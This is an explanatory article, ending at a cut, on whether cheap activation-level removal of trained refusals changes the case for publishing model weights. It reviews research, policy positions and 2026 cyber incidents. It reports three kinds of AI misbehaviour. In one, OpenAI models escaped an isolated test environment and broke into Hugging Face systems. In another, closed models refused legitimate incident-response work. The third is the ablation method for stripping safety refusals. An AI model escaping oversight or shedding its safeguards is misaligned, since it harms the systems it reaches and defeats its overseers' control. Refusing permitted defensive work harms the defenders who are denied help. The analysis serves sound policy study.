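# Does cheap activation-level jailbreaking change the case for releasing model weights?

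## Open weights, safety tuning and attacks on a model's internal activity

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and offer closed models, which the public can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. In 2024, researchers showed that anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of those refusals for a few dollars, without retraining the model, by intervening on its internal activity. The result has since been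 part of the debate over whether developers should publish weights at all.

### What a downloader gets

Weights are an ordinary computer file. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has about 117 billion weights, fills some 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which someone who downloads the weights does not have to repeat.

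People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers publish the weights but not the training code or training data. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a range of release options between fully closed and fully open. The important distinction here is between using a model on somebody else's computers and having a copy of the weights. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples, but the developer still sees what they do and can stop them.

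Someone who has a model's weights can run it offline and keep sensitive data on the premises. They can study its inner workings, fine-tune it for a minority language or for medical note-taking, and publish the altered copy, called a derivative. They can also make harmful changes. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and published the derivative, other people can use it without having that skill themselves.

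### Why release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one closed and one with open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

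*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes open release as "one-directional". A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one it has already released. Withholding a harmless model therefore delays the developer and potential users, while releasing a dangerous one is a mistake the developer cannot correct. The harm can also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

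Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could alter them in the same ways as someone who downloaded open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but says current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### Which safeguards survive

A request to a closed model typically passes through several layers of protection. A filter, often a separate and smaller model, checks the request, the model itself may refuse it, and another filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also watch for signs of misuse across many conversations, ask customers to identify themselves, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. The layers are meant to catch one another's failures, because none is reliable alone. Users still get harmful answers out of closed models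 by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's computers and are not part of the weights, so people who download the model don't get them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and a responsible company that builds on the model may use it. But a user with access to the model can leave the filter out, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and would have to replicate the protections themselves.

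| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They come with the file, and its holder can alter them |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | The gap remains unless someone trains the material back in |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's computers | The user decides whether to run any |
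| Monitoring for misuse | On the developer's computers | The developer no longer sees how people use the model |
| Account bans | In the developer's service | There is no account to close |
| Corrections and withdrawal | In the developer's service | Old copies go on working |

Preventing misuse therefore depends far more on refusals in an open-weight model than in a closed one, where they are one of several safeguards. Once someone has downloaded the weights, only refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge keep it from answering a harmful request.

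### Safety tuning and activations

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. The gpt-oss models, for example, learned from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, but at the end of it the model can only continue a text and does not yet behave dependably as an assistant. In the second stage, the developer trains the model on conversations and rewards responses that human raters prefer or that follow a written policy. Safety tuning is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals. It does not remove the knowledge needed to answer those requests, such as knowledge of chemistry.

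The activation-level attack exploits how the model represents this learned behaviour. When a model processes a text, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the gpt-oss models each list has 2,880 numbers, and the larger model has 36 layers. The model computes new activations for every text without changing its weights.

A list of 2,880 numbers describes a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the numbers, and a single number measures how far a point lies along it. Researchers widely suspect that models represent many concepts roughly as directions. For example, a passage's sentiment or topic would correspond to a direction, and activations further along it would express the concept more strongly.

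In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model's internal activity, they found a single direction on which refusal largely depended. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but most of these refusals disappeared when the researchers suppressed the direction. When they strengthened it instead, the models began to refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Suppression alone might have worked by damaging the models in some general way, but the second test suggests that the direction controls refusal specifically.

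Arditi and colleagues also showed that a matching edit to the weights has the same effect as intervening while the model runs. The change can therefore be permanent, and the altered model can be shared like any other file.

The models lost little else. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 79.8% after the change and 79.9% before it. Except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the models' scores stayed within the statistical margin of the originals. But accuracy dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some change there is unsurprising, because some of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse. The researchers considered every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed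 in some way, and they warned that the finding might not hold for larger, closed or later models.

Later work has found that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of up to five dimensions that control it, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. These findings correct the theory but offer developers little reassurance, because suppressing the safety direction still removed most safety refusals in the models that Joad and colleagues tested. Other kinds of refusal, such as those of requests too vague to answer, partly survived.

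### Willingness, knowledge and ability

An activation-level jailbreak changes only whether a model refuses a request, not what information the model has or whether the person who receives the answer can carry out the task. People can easily mistake a model without refusals for one with new capabilities.

In one small experiment, a model that had stopped refusing requests could still tell right from wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developer also publishes versions from earlier points in training. The model's internal representation of moral content formed during the first stage of training and survived the second, while the refusal mechanism came almost entirely from the second stage. Suppressing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero but barely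 changed the model's score on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75). This is one small model, and it refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, but the result agrees with the nearly unchanged examination scores in the earlier study.

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, then with its refusals removed it will still be unable to answer, or will give a confident wrong answer. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data partly for this reason. Fine-tuning can restore missing knowledge because it trains the model on new examples. The activation-level attack supplies no new examples, so it can release only knowledge the model already has. The danger of the altered model therefore depends on what the original knew, which a test of the original with its refusals intact may not reveal.

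The evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can put a model's correct answers to use. AI systems do very well on written questions and computer-based tasks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

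Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

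So few people succeeded in either group that the trial cannot rule out a real benefit from AI. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the advantage from AI at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62, and the people with AI tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced. Still, the trial shows that a model with an excellent score on a written test does not necessarily enable a beginner to do the work, so showing that a model will answer a forbidden question is not yet evidence of harm. A reassuring trial doesn't settle the matter permanently either, because the next model may know more and explain it better, and its weights cannot be withdrawn after publication.

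### Three positions

Views differ on whether cheap removal of refusals should change how developers and governments treat the release of weights. Arditi and colleagues, writing about their own discovery, held that the case for release is unchanged, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning and a cheaper method adds little. The restrictive position is that developers should not publish any model that would be dangerous without its refusals, because publishing it in effect gives everyone that version permanently. A conditional position between these two is that developers should test what each model can do once somebody has tampered with it, and hold back those that fail. Tse and colleagues develop this position in detail, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it in terms of "concrete, testable safety criteria".

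## The view that the case for release is unchanged

When Arditi and colleagues concluded that their attack left the case for release unchanged, they were drawing on an argument that supporters of open weights had already developed. In its strongest form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who held a model's weights could already remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so no careful argument for release relied on those refusals.
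2. The risk of a release is what it adds to the risk from models and tools that people already have.
3. The benefits of open weights do not depend on refusals, and a few of them require a model that does not refuse.
4. A cheaper way to remove refusals therefore adds little to the risk of release and takes nothing from the benefits.

The first premise has good support. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the benefits and risks of open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a few months before Arditi and colleagues published their paper. They listed users' ability to "fine-tune away alignment interventions" among the properties of open models, so they were already assuming that users could remove refusals when they made their case for openness.

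The conclusion also holds only if fine-tuning was already cheap and easy enough that having to do it stopped hardly anyone. The argument concerns only what the attack changes, so someone who thought in 2023 that releasing weights was too dangerous can accept all of it and still think so.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the risk that deliberate misuse of open models adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already create. An open model adds little risk when its output repeats what is already on Wikipedia, even if that output looks alarming in isolation. They adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps, and applied it to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit).

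1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. In this example, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
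3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They can run the same search tools first and repair what they find, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. A closed service can watch its users, but searching for flaws is often legitimate, so the provider may not recognise misuse.
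5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models had already extended the reach of one popular tool for finding flaws, and Google was using them to explain malicious software. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

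On this basis Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. But by the same method they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because users had fine-tuned open image generators to depict particular people, and non-experts could then run the altered models on a laptop or phone. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

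An activation-level attack belongs in the fourth step. It adds to the risk of open models if it enables misuse by people who could not have managed fine-tuning. It makes no difference to misuse that a model would have helped with even without the attack, including much of the search for software flaws.

### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

The assumptions in the sixth step soon came into doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and at first gave it only to selected companies so they could repair their own systems. Some commentators argued that an equally capable open-weight model would let many people attack systems not yet repaired. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open OLMo models, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

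Lambert pointed out that people had raised similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both had passed. This is weak evidence about a far more capable model, and he conceded that the threat to software was more tangible than the biological risks discussed around GPT-4. He put more weight on the delay between a closed laboratory developing a capability and open developers reproducing it, which he estimated at 6 to 18 months. That delay gives defenders time to prepare.

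Lambert also argued that few people could run such a model even if they could download it. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size might have 8 trillion weights and need around 100 high-end data-centre processors, at a cost of about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to treat these figures as established. If they are roughly right, the cost would rule out casual users but not organised crime. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department links more than $100 million in ransom payments to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers. That sum would pay for 10,000 days of running the model at Lambert's estimate.

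Lambert thought cyber abuse might be a red line beyond which releasing a model becomes "morally grey". He asked for independent measurements of what Mythos and its open rivals could do.

The delay proved shorter than Lambert expected. In another Interconnects post that spring, he wrote that he did not expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. Uren reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relayed the institute's finding that the gap in cyber ability had shrunk that year. China's Z.AI then released GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have reached Mythos's level. His lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) dates the release to August, four months after the Mythos announcement.

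This tested his argument. Early in the autumn, more than a month after the release, he wrote that little had visibly changed, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration rather than a new order of risk. Within weeks, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October".

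In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but said he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and now doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. He discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert stressed that finding a browser flaw like this is only one stage of a real attack, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page.

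The events of October do not settle the question. The surge in disclosures partly reflects defenders' work, because people can repair a published flaw, and Lambert does not tie the surge to open models in particular. But he relied on a lack of public evidence over a few weeks, and victims may discover or report a break-in much later.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open weights found a more concrete example in July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the site's public models.

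To work out what had happened, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A later company report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

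The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's computers. Hugging Face said that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

Refusals therefore did hinder the defenders, but the episode provides only limited evidence about the effect of removing them. The model Hugging Face named is Z.AI's own release, not a derivative with its refusals removed, so a standard open-weight model was enough. Hugging Face also described the obstacle as the providers' guardrails, which may include filters outside the model as well as trained refusals. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

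The attack itself did not involve an open-weight model. OpenAI later reported that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability. They escaped from an isolated test environment, where OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng (2026) argues for openness by observing that a closed model launched the attack, other closed models failed to help against it, and an open one assisted the defence. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. But he compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm mostly according to how someone uses it, and he would put more effort into responsible use than into making the tool itself safe. He also accuses some closed developers of stoking fear to win regulation that would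 hold back their competitors.

Uren drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same incident. He agreed that defenders have good reasons to use open-weight models, and he opposed an outright US ban on foreign ones. But the intruder was a highly capable system with its safeguards turned off, and he argued that people will have similar systems once open-weight models reach that level and somebody removes their refusals. He expected this to happen soon.

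The two writers differ over who gains more when attackers and defenders have the same model. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the case for defenders, arguing that without open models, only a few wealthy organisations would have the strongest tools, and everyone else would have to face capable attackers without them. But defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), itself a defence of openness, notes that the people and systems responsible for repairs often cannot keep up with the reports they already receive. Until they can, a tool that finds flaws faster may help attackers more than defenders.

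Many people in this debate have something to gain. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and closed developers compete with the companies that publish open models. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

### Benefits that do not depend on refusals

Incident response is one of several legitimate jobs that refusals can obstruct. Security testers have permission to do much of what attackers do, and their requests to a model are often indistinguishable from an attacker's. Kapoor and colleagues describe social scientists who simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output.

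Most of the other benefits don't depend on whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Researchers can keep an open model indefinitely, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Outside auditors and journalists can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Companies adapt open models in different ways, which reduces the chance that a single failure will affect all their products.

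Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these benefits. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, and developers often withhold that data. Developers of open models usually see less of how people use their models, so they have less to learn from. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

The political argument for openness is about who controls the technology. The developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it, while people with the weights can decide differently. Lambert's lecture lists resistance to concentrated power among the main reasons people want open models, alongside science, freedom and commercial interest. In his April post, he objected to relying on "a single private company" to judge the security of infrastructure the whole world uses.

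The Stimson Center describes how quickly access to a closed model can change. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, except when it suspected them of using the answers to train another model. After researchers protested, it apologised and began telling those users too. On 12 June Amazon told the White House that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not easily apply the ban, so it withdrew both models. Foreign customers had no say in these decisions, and the Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese models as a result.

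A company that already had an equivalent set of weights would have kept working. Still, the Stimson Center accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, and wanting to spread power does not determine how much risk is worth accepting to do so. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework does not provide a way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they do not present it as a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model.

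### Small increases that add up

Another weakness of comparing each release with what is already available is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the existing risk by less than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5%. Every release passes the test, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so two developers can take turns justifying their releases by pointing to each other's.

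The framework can avoid this drift. Its second and third steps describe the risk and the defences in a world without open models, so earlier open releases would not count as part of the background. Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with other starting points, including hypothetical ones. The drift appears when analysts use the latest open model as the baseline. A fixed baseline prevents it because all the small increases then count towards one total.

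A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because the older models are still in circulation. If a developer withholds a model that is only slightly more dangerous than those people already have, the world gets only slightly safer, however much the danger has grown since 2023. Comparing a model with the latest open one shows how much safety its developer would gain by withholding it. A government writing a rule for all developers needs the comparison with a fixed year, which shows how much danger the general practice of releasing weights has added. For GLM-5.3, the estimate of added danger could differ sharply depending on whether the baseline is GLM-5.2, which was two months older and free to download, or Mythos, which few people could use.

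Tse and colleagues accept comparison with existing tools but think a single check on the day of release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further and models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. The researchers propose deciding in advance which developments should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation would catch some increases in risk that the first comparison missed, but the weights would already be public, so the results could only guide defences and the next release.

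## The view that dangerous models should not be released

People who want dangerous models withheld agree with their opponents that anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, but they conclude that a developer should judge a model as if it had no refusals when deciding whether to publish it. They argue that some capabilities, such as competent help with making a pathogen, would be too dangerous to give to everyone without restriction, and that a model with those capabilities should stay closed because nobody can recall published weights.

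The activation-level attack supports the first step of this argument. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to cut GLM-5.3's refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. A developer can't reasonably assume that nobody else will spend that much. Other people posted altered versions online within days of the model's release.

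The attack does not support the second step, that some capabilities are too dangerous for unrestricted use. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that a model that answers does not necessarily enable a beginner to do the work. So a person can accept that refusals give no protection after release and still think that no existing model is dangerous enough to withhold. But developers can no longer answer questions about a model's capabilities by pointing to its refusals.

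### An argument from 2023

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the year before Arditi and colleagues published their attack. They pointed to cruder ways of removing safeguards. Deleting one line of code switched off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and fine-tuning could undo a language model's safety tuning. They thought a graduate course in machine learning would teach someone enough to do the fine-tuning.

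They also pointed out that an attacker needs little computing once somebody else has paid for the training. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. An attacker might need only a few answers, if one of them revealed a flaw in the software behind critical infrastructure.

Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software makes it safer, because more people find and repair its flaws. Seger and colleagues accepted this for ordinary software but doubted that it applied to advanced AI. Using a framework by Shevlane and Dafoe, they considered what attackers and defenders would have known without publication, how well each side can use what it learns, and how easily defenders can develop and distribute a repair. In ordinary software, attackers can often find a flaw for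 themselves, a patch usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. When a model gives dangerous help, researchers may not know which part of it to change, and the remedy may instead lie in how society guards against misuse. Users also have less reason to install a safety update than a software patch, because the patch protects them while the update often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues concluded that publication would favour attackers, but they called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

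The permanence of a release adds to the risk because a developer can assess a model only as it stands beforehand. People later find ways to make it more capable, by fine-tuning it on new material or connecting it to other software. Seger and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a system that gave a language model 17 chemistry tools. A model that looks harmless at release could become dangerous two years later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it.

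Defences may also improve in those two years. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as people patch those flaws, although many systems stay unpatched for years. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than patches, so the argument from permanence is stronger for biology than for hacking.

Seger and colleagues held that openness had so far done substantial net good, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, and advised developers to withhold models that posed such risks "at least initially", since better defences might make release safe later. According to Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil society organisations, also recommended against open release of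 the most capable models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The argument returned in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

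Amodei's reasons, including the permanence of a release, are close to those of Seger and colleagues. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he saw a strong imbalance between attack and defence in biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case.

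Amodei's policy proposal was milder than a general refusal to release model weights. In its statement on the letter, Anthropic agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that the company wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

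In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and that this significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from it.

In mid-August, before the weights were public, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his post linked to GLM-5.3. By then, OpenAI was giving its own cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders.

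Brockman's warning supports the claim that such models are dangerous, but he neither asked Z.AI to withhold the weights nor concluded that developers should withhold such models. He urged companies to search their systems with AI agents and fix what they found before attackers had the same tools, and he thought AI might eventually make defence easier than attack. OpenAI's wider position is unclear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position, but within days OpenAI had signed the letter that Anthropic would not sign.

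Both companies sell access to closed models, and restricting open ones would weaken their competitors. Like Ng, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies. Lawfare repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the administration for a ban every three to five months. No company is named in the claim, so it does not show that Amodei's denial was false.

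A company's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not make them wrong. Google has much the same interest in closed models as Anthropic and signed the letter anyway. Outsiders can also test some of the claims, because anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. But CAISI also put it about four months behind the best American models, which Vonk says is a less convenient finding for Anthropic.

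### What a closed model's safeguards are worth

Closed models sometimes help attackers too, so their advantage depends on how many harmful attempts their safeguards stop. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people make the same number of harmful attempts, *N*, with a closed model and with an open one. Let *s* be the share of attempts that a model's safeguards stop, and *h* the average harm from an attempt that gets through. The expected harm is then:

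*N* × (1 − *s*) × *h*

A closed model whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts has an expected harm of 0.05 × *N* × *h*. An open model whose safeguards stop none has an expected harm of *N* × *h*, with its own value of *h*. The two are equal only if the open model is one-twentieth as hazardous per attempt. If the closed model's safeguards stop only 50% of attempts, the two are equal when the open model is half as hazardous.

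| Share of attempts the closed model's safeguards stop | How many times less hazardous the open model must be |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |

These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. The required ratio rises steeply near the top of the table, so someone who overestimates closed safeguards by a few points there will greatly overestimate the advantage of keeping a model closed. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, though the provider might close the account first.

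Nobody has a good measure of hazard per attempt. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, which is the right comparison for *h*. On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%, a ratio of nearly five. On ExploitBench, which also tests this ability, the scores were 61.1% and 100%, a ratio of 1.6. If hazard were proportional to either score, the best American model would be less than five times as hazardous as GLM-5.3, not 20 times. But no one has shown that it is proportional, and an attacker may need only one success.

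The calculation also leaves out the benefits of release, so an open model could cause more harm than a closed one and still be worth publishing. Detection favours closed models, because a provider that notices an attempt can act against the person behind it even if the model has already answered. The availability of other models weakens the case for keeping a model closed, because anyone it blocks can switch to an equally capable open model if one exists.

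### Where the threshold lies

Critics can object that this view would forbid all open models. People can strip the refusals from any of them, and almost any model without refusals will help with something harmful.

The objection fails because the view rules out releasing a model only if it could cause catastrophic harm without refusals, and many models could not. Seger and colleagues were concerned with extreme harm, and cite a definition that involves tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Writing insults or a clumsy scam falls far below that threshold. According to a summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI further trained copies of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and tested them before releasing the model. A developer can therefore assume that a model's refusals will fail and still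 release it.

The line is hard to place, though, partly because developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had this ability, as *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. To cover either case, a rule would have to bar publishing any model that might be dangerous, not just models shown to be dangerous. Brockman has admitted that OpenAI underestimated its own models' abilities in real attacks, which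 is an argument for the stricter rule.

Test scores do not provide an obvious cut-off either. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench, allowing partial credit and counting the best of three attempts. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and got 12%. A law with a 50% limit would ban or permit the model depending on whose scoring method it used.

General ability is also a poor guide. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a broad index of intelligence tests, but in Z.AI's own testing GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Z.AI had built GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4%, and had not set out to improve exploit-building so much. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could in principle have done something similar. A threshold based only on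 what a model can do on release day would not account for such later gains.

Open models are also approaching any fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before the gap shrank. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found Anthropic's support for open models without "dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. That condition could soon exclude all the leading open models, though not smaller or weaker ones.

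Seger and colleagues would raise the limit on what released models can do as society becomes better able to withstand attacks. In software, that would mean allowing the release of models with a given level of hacking ability once defenders had fixed most of the flaws such models could find. A developer would then have to assess the world's defences as well as the model.

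## The view that release should depend on tests and conditions

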